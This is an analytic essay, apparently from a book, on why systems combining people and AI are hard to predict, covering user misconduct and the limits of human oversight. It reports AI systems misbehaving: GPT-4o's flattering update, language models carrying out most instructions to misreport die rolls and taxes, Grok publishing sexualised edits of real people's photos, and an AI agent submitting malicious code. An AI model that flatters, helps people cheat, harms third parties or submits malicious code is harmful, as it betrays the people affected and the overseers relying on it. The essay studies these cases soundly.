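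Simulating users who vary too little is a serious fault when a few unusual users can decide the outcome. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than three standard deviations above the average attack a chatbot. That is about 1,350 people in every million. If a simulated population has the right average but half the spread, the same level of hostility is six of its standard deviations above the average, and only about one simulated person in a billion reaches it. A developer who tested a chatbot on a million simulated people would almost certainly see no attacks.

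Calibration against human data can correct some of this, and *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* treats it as the source of a simulation's validity. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls for tests of how well twins correspond to people. But the most relevant data for a new machine would show how people behave with it, and those data don't exist until people have used it. Simulated populations are therefore better for exploring what might go wrong, or for extending a trial to slightly different conditions, than for replacing the trial.

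### Releasing a machine in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new machine to a small share of its users, watches what happens, and then extends or withdraws access. People use the machine for their own purposes, and the company can follow them longer than a laboratory trial would last.

Records of real use can be very large. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions over 28 weeks in 2025 on Symptomate, a public website that advises people on how urgently they need care. Visitors could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The records include symptoms, the number of questions, the advice given, and what people said they would do next. But stated intentions don't show what people did or whether the advice was right. Because visitors chose the format themselves, any difference in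 results may also reflect differences between the people who chose each one. A company can avoid this by assigning formats at random.

A small release can miss a rare harm simply because it has too few users. If a harm affects none of the first n users, then with 95 per cent confidence its true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 users without a case, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Among 500 million users, ChatGPT's weekly total in spring 2025, that rate would mean 150,000 people harmed.

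Even this calculation assumes that later users will resemble the earlier ones and that the effect doesn't depend on how many people have the machine. Hybrid systems often break these assumptions. A small private release of Tay would have given trolls no audience. In the German petrol market, somebody who tested the pricing software at only one station in each competing pair, or stopped measuring after six months, would have found no rise in margins.

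Through monitoring, a company also finds only what it measures. The users who tried GPT-4o's flattering update seemed to like it, so more of the same data would have strengthened the case for launching it. Staged release works best for harms that appear quickly, leave a trace in the records, and stop when the company withdraws the machine.

### Why air travel is predictable

Many hybrid systems work reliably, so combining people with machines doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable. Civil aviation depends on pilots, controllers, mechanics and machines that constantly respond to each other, and passengers still have good reason to expect to arrive.

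An airline can mainly predict a range of outcomes. It can expect nearly all its flights to land safely and some to be late, without knowing which ones or what the crew will say on the way. Aviation keeps this range narrow by controlling much of what varies elsewhere. Airlines select and train pilots, regulators license them, and crews and controllers follow shared procedures. A conventional autopilot doesn't learn from the habits of the people who fly with it. Almost everyone involved wants the flight to land safely, much as the miners who shared a pay note all wanted the coal to come out. Passengers are untrained, but they have very little influence on how the aircraft flies.

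Boyd could fairly reply that much of this predictability came from decades of experience. Investigators learned from flights and crashes, and the industry changed its equipment and procedures in response. That record is useful because future flights will be much like past ones.

A public chatbot has few of these advantages. Anyone can use it for almost anything, without training, and the company may replace the model before the model has much of a record. A chatbot that helped trained nurses with a fixed set of questions, and changed only after a new trial, would be much closer to aviation. Results from testing it together with those nurses might then hold for years.

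## The assumption that users will behave morally

In *Hybrid Information Systems*, Boyd observes that there was no design for the people who talked to Tay, "only an assumption of moral behavior". A design that makes this assumption relies, without saying so, on people acting decently, and has nothing in place for when they do not. Microsoft did not rely on it completely, since Peter Lee wrote that his team had prepared for many types of abuse. In most designs, safeguards stop some abuse and the designer relies on users' restraint for the rest.

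### Two meanings of "expect"

A shopkeeper expects customers to pay for what they take, both as a prediction and as a demand. She knows the prediction is wrong about a few of them, so she keeps the expensive goods behind the counter. The demand still applies to everyone, and a thief can't defend himself by pointing out that theft is common. People can also predict behavior without making a moral demand about it. A company can safely predict that most users won't read a long page of instructions, but hardly anyone would say that those users had wronged it.

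Boyd's phrase covers both demanding that users behave morally and predicting that they will. Microsoft was entitled to demand that people not use Tay to abuse the game designer Zoe Quinn, but that gave it no reason to predict that they would comply on a network known for harassment. Even if past users acted wrongly, saying so doesn't help a designer predict what future users will do.

Users can also cause a system to fail without doing anything wrong. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, the participant who wrote "terrible headache" without saying how suddenly it began showed a lack of skill, because they did not know that this detail mattered. Somebody who understands an instruction and ignores it has failed to comply, which is not always wrong, since the instruction may be a bad one. A person fails morally when they know what their conduct will do to others and have no good reason for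 it.

The remedies differ too. Training and a clearer screen help people who lack skill, and a better rule or explanation may help with compliance. These remedies do little about people who misuse a system deliberately, such as Tay's attackers, who were skilled and taught each other.

### Why a decent majority is not enough

Suppose that a share p of the public is hostile and that n people use a machine, each independently of the others. The chance that none of them is hostile is

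(1 − p)ⁿ

Even if only one user in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that a group of 5,000 includes no hostile users is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The machine will almost certainly have at least one hostile user, and on average it will have five. With 693 users, the chance of having at least one is about even. For a 99 per cent chance of having none among 5,000, only about one person in 500,000 could be hostile. A trial with 100 people, however, has a 90 per cent chance of including no hostile users.

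Hostile users often act together, as Tay's attackers did. Suppose that hostile people make up the same share of the public but always arrive in groups of fifty. Any 5,000 users will then include a tenth of a group on average, and the chance that they include none rises to about 90 per cent. But when a group does come, fifty people attack at once. A quiet first week is therefore weaker evidence of safety if attackers organise.

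People also choose which machines to use, so hostile people can be much more common among a chatbot's users than in the population if the chatbot offers them something they want, such as the audience Twitter provided for Tay's worst posts.

### When a few users matter

Whether five hostile users do any damage depends on what the machine does with their input. Suppose it averages everyone's ratings of a film on a scale from 0 to 10. If a share p of the users rate the film h and the rest give it an average of m, the result moves from m by p × (h − m). With one hostile user in 1,000, the decent majority keeps the result from moving by more than a hundredth of a point.

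Good behaviour by other users does not protect a machine that copies or acts on single inputs. Tay's "repeat after me" command let one person make the chatbot post a sentence by typing it. Tay did not combine that sentence with other users' messages, so their good behaviour could not change the post.

Many adaptive machines lie between these cases, and a system that seems to average its users may not give them equal weight. If it counts messages instead of people, and one user in 1,000 is hostile and sends 100 times as many messages as each of the others, hostile users supply about 9 per cent of the material. They can also dominate subjects that other users rarely mention. Suppose a chatbot stores a million messages, of which only 1,000 are hostile, but all the hostile ones concern a historical event that ordinary users have mentioned 100 times. Hostile messages then make up 0.1 per cent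 of the store but about 91 per cent of the messages about that event. A chatbot that searches its store for a reply, as XiaoIce did, would mostly find hostile messages when the event came up.

Averaging equally over many people therefore works as a defence, but only for machines that can do their job by averaging. A chatbot can't, because it has to answer each user individually.

The figure of one in 1,000 is also only an illustration, and it applies to people who set out to cause harm. In experiments, far larger shares of ordinary people take advantage of a machine, or use one to cheat, when doing so is rewarding and comfortable.

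### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played a one-off game for money with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, and both get 30 points. If she continues, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for himself with nothing for her. Each point was worth two cents. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same position, and the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

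In three of the other games, both players choose without knowing the other's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns more by defecting. In Stag Hunt, that player earns 100 points by cooperating and only 50 by defecting, so exploiting a partner gains nothing. In the last game, Reciprocity, one player takes a risk to be kind, and the other then chooses whether to share equally or keep everything. The table shows how often people cooperated.

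| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |

The large gap is among second players in the Trust game. Distrust can't explain it, because these players knew that their partner had already cooperated. In each of the four standard games, people predicted about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. This evidence is clearer than that from the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a general distrust of bots could have explained part of the result. A wish to beat the AI doesn't fit the results either, because in Stag Hunt people could have earned more than the AI by giving up some of their own earnings, and few did.

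In the Reciprocity game, people who kept everything felt much less guilty when their partner was an AI. Weaker guilt seems the most natural explanation for why these people exploited the AI, but it raises a doubt about whether they did anything wrong. Karpus and colleagues remark that exploiting a cooperative machine that cannot feel may be rational in many situations. An AI agent has no use for 70 points. In some of the later experiments, the AI's earnings went to the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but an institution's loss less clearly harms anyone. The experiments don't show what people would do if a particular person stood to lose.

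The smaller gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are also less certain than they look. They pass a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. When the researchers repeated Chicken during the pandemic, people cooperated more than before, and the exploitation was somewhat weaker. The Trust result held up. The general pattern also has wider support. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present.

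This response varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). Among second players in the Trust game, 56 per cent of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI, compared with 34 per cent of the Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with people and AI agents at almost the same rate, 41 and 42 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for the Americans.

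Karpus and colleagues' conclusion that exploitation of this kind is absent in Japan is a little too strong. Japanese second players cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with people (56 against 66 per cent), and the study was too small to tell whether that gap was real. There is better evidence that the Japanese exploited the AI less than the Americans did, but it isn't clear why. Some writers suggest that a tradition of attributing souls to objects explains it, though surveys disagree about whether people in Japan think better of robots than Westerners do, and a comparison of two countries can't separate one cultural difference from all the others.

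The finding still matters for anyone who relies on users' restraint. A delivery robot that waits for gaps in a crowd might get through one city but get stuck in another with the same software. Han and colleagues warn that exploiting AI systems may become normal if rules require the systems to cooperate with every individual user. The obvious remedy is to let machines learn from their encounters, but they could then come to predict less cooperation and offer less, which would also hurt considerate users.

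### Lying to a machine

Lying to an insurance company's chatbot has a victim, unlike taking points from an AI agent, which may not. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) tested whether people lie more when no person receives the lie. Students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results, earning two Swiss francs for each successful toss. Nobody else could see the coin, and the students knew that nobody would ask them about their reports.

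The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate how much lying there was. Honest reports would average 50 per cent successes. If people report a share r, and nobody lies to his own disadvantage, the share of unsuccessful tosses that they turned into successes is

(r − 0.5)/0.5 = 2r − 1

Students who reported to a person in a voice call claimed about 53.8 per cent successes, so they had misreported 7.6 per cent of their losing tosses. Those who filled in an online form claimed about 61.7 per cent, so they had misreported 23.4 per cent of theirs. The online group cheated three times as much, although the coin and the pay were the same for both groups and neither could be punished.

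Two further conditions help explain the difference. Students who typed their results to a person in a chat claimed 55.9 per cent successes, close to the figure for the voice call, so writing instead of speaking was not the main cause. Students who phoned an automated system with the experimenters' recorded voices claimed 60.1 per cent, nearly as many as with the form, so a human voice apparently had little effect unless a person was on the line.

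Maréchal and colleagues think that people were protecting their reputation with the listener. Reports of eight, nine or ten successes, which look suspicious, were almost three times as common with a machine as with a person, while reports of six or seven were about equally common with both. Two earlier studies had found no significant difference between telephone and computer, but they changed both the listener and the mode of communication. The recorded voice, from 2014, could not react to anything, so the Zurich results can't rule out that a modern chatbot would embarrass people more by questioning a report of ten successes.

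In a second experiment, students could choose between the call and the form. They split almost evenly, but those who had claimed more successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points per success. This complicates calculations about the hostile minority. A company that opens an automated channel beside a staffed one may find more dishonesty there, both because the same people behave worse and because people who behave worse are more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that companies could use customers' choice of channel to decide whom to audit, but this would be hard on honest customers who dislike telephoning.

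### Getting a machine to do it

People can also use a machine to cheat for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and were paid for each roll they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of three ways of instructing a program to report for them.

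| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of examples, from honest to always six | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

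In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program, regardless of how they could instruct it, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly a person has to state the dishonest instruction. Writing the rule "if the die shows one, report six" spells out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result without stating it. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the reason, at least for the training examples, because a separate group mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each set would behave. So this was a moral failure, though a small one, since nobody could gain more than 25 cents.

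The 15 per cent figure counts only participants who chose full accuracy, the extreme setting on a dial with seven settings. If everyone had turned the dial at random, one in seven, or 14 per cent, would have counted as honest. Participants who chose the setting next to full accuracy may have thought of themselves as nearly honest, or may just have avoided the end of the scale, as people often do. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves, so the effect is real, but the figure doesn't show that 85 per cent of people cheat when given a dial.

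Instructions in ordinary language gave results closer to those of explicit rules. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for human agents and for GPT-4, and they classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human agents. In a version about tax, where the money went to the Red Cross, people asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, telling it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for a human agent.

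The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Delegating to these models instead of people would therefore increase cheating even if the number of dishonest requests stayed the same.

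A clerk who files claims for an office may refuse to lie. This safeguard doesn't appear in any specification because nobody designed it, so a company that replaces her with a program may not notice that it has removed the safeguard. The system then depends entirely on the person giving the order to behave morally.

Designers can restore some of the refusal. The researchers added warnings to the models' instructions, from a general reminder about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. In the die game, any of these warnings mostly stopped GPT-4 from cheating. The three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly went on cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's message. A company can explicitly ban only misconduct it has thought of. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often or less often.

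Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. An agent that keeps contributing in that game benefits both the person who delegated to it and the group, whereas the die game rewarded only lying. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people were about as considerate when a partner had chosen to have a language model decide for them as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial choices).

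### Politeness towards computers

Older evidence suggests that people treat computers considerately. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which a computer taught people some facts, tested them and then asked them to evaluate its performance. People rated it more favourably when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a computer in another room or on paper. They seemed to be sparing its feelings, though they denied this when asked. Nass and others used such results to develop the theory that computers are social actors (CASA), which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines that behave a little like people.

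The theory may be out of date. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) notes that Nass's participants used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing, at a time when few homes had the internet. A computer that asked users to rate its performance was a novelty then. People who have since dismissed thousands of requests for feedback may feel no need to answer another one kindly. They may well still be polite to chatbots, which, unlike desktop software, hold conversations.

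Even a strong politeness effect would not contradict the experiments on cheating. Nass's participants lost nothing by giving a generous rating, while the Zurich students gave up two francs if they honestly reported a failed coin toss. People can say "please" to a chatbot and then lie to it about a claim. A designer therefore learns rather little from thousands of courteous messages about how the same users will behave when they can profit from misconduct.

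Rudeness isn't good evidence of misconduct either. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) points out that insulting an AI assistant doesn't hurt it, and that it is unclear whether people who insult machines go on to treat other people worse. Safeguards are most needed for conduct that affects people through the machine.

### Grok's image editing

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. X had just made it easy to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Users replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok published the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

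The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the requests behind them, so the total includes invented people and perhaps some users who had asked for pictures of themselves. We therefore can't tell from the total how many people Grok undressed against their will, but even a small fraction of 3 million would be a very large number of victims.

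On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Limiting access to subscribers still relied on users' restraint, though it made them easier to identify, which may have deterred some. The later measures restricted what Grok would produce.

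Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to establish whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them. None of these steps was a finding that either company had broken the law.

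### Whether "misuse" is the right word

A person who had Grok undress a classmate did something wrong, however easy it was, and in that sense "misuse" is accurate. But the word also suggests that somebody turned a product away from its purpose, as when a burglar forces a window with a screwdriver. That fits Grok less well, because the feature altered other people's pictures on request, as it was meant to. If the campaign group's estimate is roughly right, sexualised images were about 65 per cent of everything Grok's account produced in those eleven days, which makes them the feature's main use.

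The die-roll experiments give a further reason for caution. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to the dial or the written rules, so the two groups were similar in character on average, and their honesty differed because of the interface. Each dishonest act can fairly be called misuse, but that doesn't explain why people cheated so much more with one interface than with the other. Anyone who settles for "misuse" as the explanation will look for the cause only in the users.

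Many useful tools make bad conduct easy. People have long been able to undress a classmate in a picture with photo-editing software, and few blame its makers. But that took skill and time, and the person had to do each step himself, much like a participant who had to write out the rule for a false report. Grok needed only one short sentence, did the editing itself and supplied the audience. Its makers could have designed each of these differently.

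Boyd places too much of the blame for Tay on its users, arguing that the chatbot was not the source of the problem and that changing it therefore did not solve it. The users were malicious, but their malice alone could not have produced a public post under Tay's name. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how the machine will carry out their wishes, and making it the default that people do a task themselves. Neither measure requires users to behave better. X was also able to announce a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing within about three weeks, without any change in its users.

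## The assumption that human overseers will correct the machine

A company that can't count on users to behave well may put a person in charge of the machine, such as a loan officer who reviews a program's recommendations or an operator who watches over an automated plant. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government use of AI.

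To correct a machine's error, an overseer has to notice it, judge correctly what to do, and then do it. If she manages each step four times in five, she corrects only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). She may also change outputs that were right.

### Noticing that something is wrong

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft, explains why people are poorly suited to watching a reliable machine. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

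Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, a controller that keeps the pressure steady will pump harder, and the gauge will look normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Someone who reads a program's recommendations one by one has more to do than an operator watching a steady gauge, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her. But rare errors are still hard to catch. If she reviews 200 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she encounters about one error per working week. After months of approving nearly everything, she has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be right.

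Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation.

### Judging whether the machine is right

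Companies often install a machine because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The overseer can't follow the machine's reasoning as it works, so at best she can judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested how professionals judge such advice. They report the study in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* and describe the set-up in more detail in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

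First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to work out as many sums of four numbers as they could. In the other, each borrowed 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained programs to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" programs left both out.

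Next, 1,411 professionals each made twelve choices between pairs of these applicants. Those from human resources hired people to do the sums, and those from banking lent the money. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did. About a third chose unaided, and the others saw recommendations from a generic or a fair program. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which kind of program they had, and warned those with a generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

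The professionals followed both kinds of program equally often, though not very often, and rated them as equally fair. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The table compares the average results of the applicants they chose with those of the applicants the programs recommended.

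| Task and program | Chosen applicants | Recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no program | 109.1 units repaid | – |
| Lending, generic program | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair program | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no program | 59.1 sums done | – |
| Hiring, generic program | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair program | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without a program, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and having one did not improve their results. They would have earned more by following either kind of program. But the researchers did not test the programs on a separate set of applicants, so the programs may look better here than they were.

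The effects on discrimination were mixed. Professionals who chose unaided tended to favour women, and this tendency disappeared with the fair program. According to the conference paper and the summary of the full report, the generic program turned it into a bias against women. The detailed results in the full report are milder. On average, the generic program's preference for men counteracted the professionals' preference for women, and a bias against women appeared among the male professionals. The generic program also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they chose unaided. The fair program did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italians.

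Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, which fits how rarely they followed the advice. But overseers who discount good and bad advice equally give no particular protection against the bad advice, and the generic program still shifted choices against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, says that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

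The choices were artificial. The professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, and several later complained that they had no feedback on whether they or the program had been right. A manager who has interviewed someone in person may have better grounds for disagreeing with a program.

### When a pair does worse than the machine

Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases. Its overseer corrects a share c of its errors but also spoils a share s of its right answers. After her review, the share of right answers is

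a + (1 − a)c − as

The review improves accuracy only if

c/s > a/(1 − a)

To improve on the accuracy of a machine that is right 73 per cent of the time, an overseer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times. An overseer who changes right and wrong answers equally often reduces accuracy whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

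Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give two examples from a study in which people saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying bird pictures were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

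According to the formula, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors about birds. If they corrected a third of its errors about hotel reviews, they must also have changed about 18 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, drawn from 106 experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average results in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The pair scored 0.46 above people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

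The last figure matters most for oversight because it covers cases where a person had the final say over a machine that was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They did not test this directly, but it fits Bainbridge's argument. If they are right, overseers are least useful with the machines that companies have most reason to install. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference on average.

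*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up from the same team, again found that human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 across 171 comparisons. The margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so this isn't evidence that pairs have become worse. AI advice did help people, who scored 0.53 higher with it than alone. That matters where the law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine, but it doesn't show that adding a person improves a machine's decisions.

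Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, while a company may want an overseer mainly to prevent a few disasters. Suppose a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, and missing an error does 50 times as much harm as spoiling a right answer. An overseer then needs to be only about twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to prevent as much harm as she causes. This is the best argument for keeping an overseer who lowers average accuracy, but it holds only if she notices the dangerous errors, which are often the rarest.

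### Intervening in time

An overseer who spots a fault may still be unable to fix it. In Bainbridge's account, an experienced plant operator moves the process smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decline without use, so someone who used to run the plant by hand but has since only monitored it may handle it like a beginner. He then can't easily tell whether the fault or his own actions are causing the swings. He also takes over just when the plant is behaving unusually and is harder to control than normal.

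Knowledge of the process declines as well. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which they can't do if they only watch. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on her paper, says that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or for. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how often operators fail when they take over.

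Even a skilled person needs time to understand the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once in an emergency has to decide with very little information. Bainbridge thought the response to failures that take only seconds had to be automatic, and that engineers should not build a plant if they couldn't automate the response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. In the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, for example, no overseer could have read the market and halted trading as quickly as the exchange's automatic safeguard did.

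Overseers of slower systems often have time to correct the machine but lack the authority. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a machine's output can gain authority from an organisation's rules. Bank staff, for example, have a good reason to follow a program's recommendations if they must justify every departure from them but never have to justify following them.

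An overseer with plenty of authority may also intervene for the wrong reasons. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual control. She connects this with how much skill matters to people. Monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives people no chance to maintain the skills they would need in an emergency.

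### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

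Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers can remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". But awareness may not help much. In the Commission's experiment, professionals knew that the generic program might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair one.

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each missed 30 per cent of false matches independently of the other, both would miss only 9 per cent. But both start from the match the machine proposed, so they may well make the same mistakes.

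The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such rules can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can answer that the algorithm only advises and an official makes the decision. This makes the algorithm easier to accept, although nobody has fixed its faults. If the official can't detect those faults, the agency has adopted a faulty system because of a safeguard that doesn't work. The agency and the seller can also blame the official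 when something goes wrong.

Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the method behind it was a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not let the scores determine the sentence. The court thus relied on judges to correct for a method that they could not inspect either.

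Green has a strong case that these policies promise more than people can deliver. It is harder to show how many algorithms governments would have rejected without that promise. Some governments might have adopted the same algorithms with no oversight. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. This would prevent agencies from citing oversight as a safeguard before anyone had checked whether it works.

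### Where overseers help

The bird experiment suggests that overseers help when they are better at the task than the machine. They may also have information the machine lacks. The professionals in the Commission's study believed they could judge individual circumstances and personal qualities better than a program, though they had little chance to prove it in the experiment.

Overseers also need to learn whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, and identifies outcome feedback and AI explanations as promising ways to improve results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from explanations, so perhaps people can use an explanation only if they later find out whether the answer was right. This is uncertain because the re-analysis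 compares different experiments, and the paper calls for new ones designed to test the idea.

Practice can maintain operators' skills. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, train on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

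It also helps if checking is part of the overseer's ordinary work and she has the power to refuse. In a UK test in summer 2026, a maintainer of an open-source software project, who decides which code the project accepts, rejected malicious code from an AI agent.

A company can give people and machines separate parts of a task instead of having a person check every decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that fixed this division in advance. On average, the combined result was 0.22 above the better of the two alone, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

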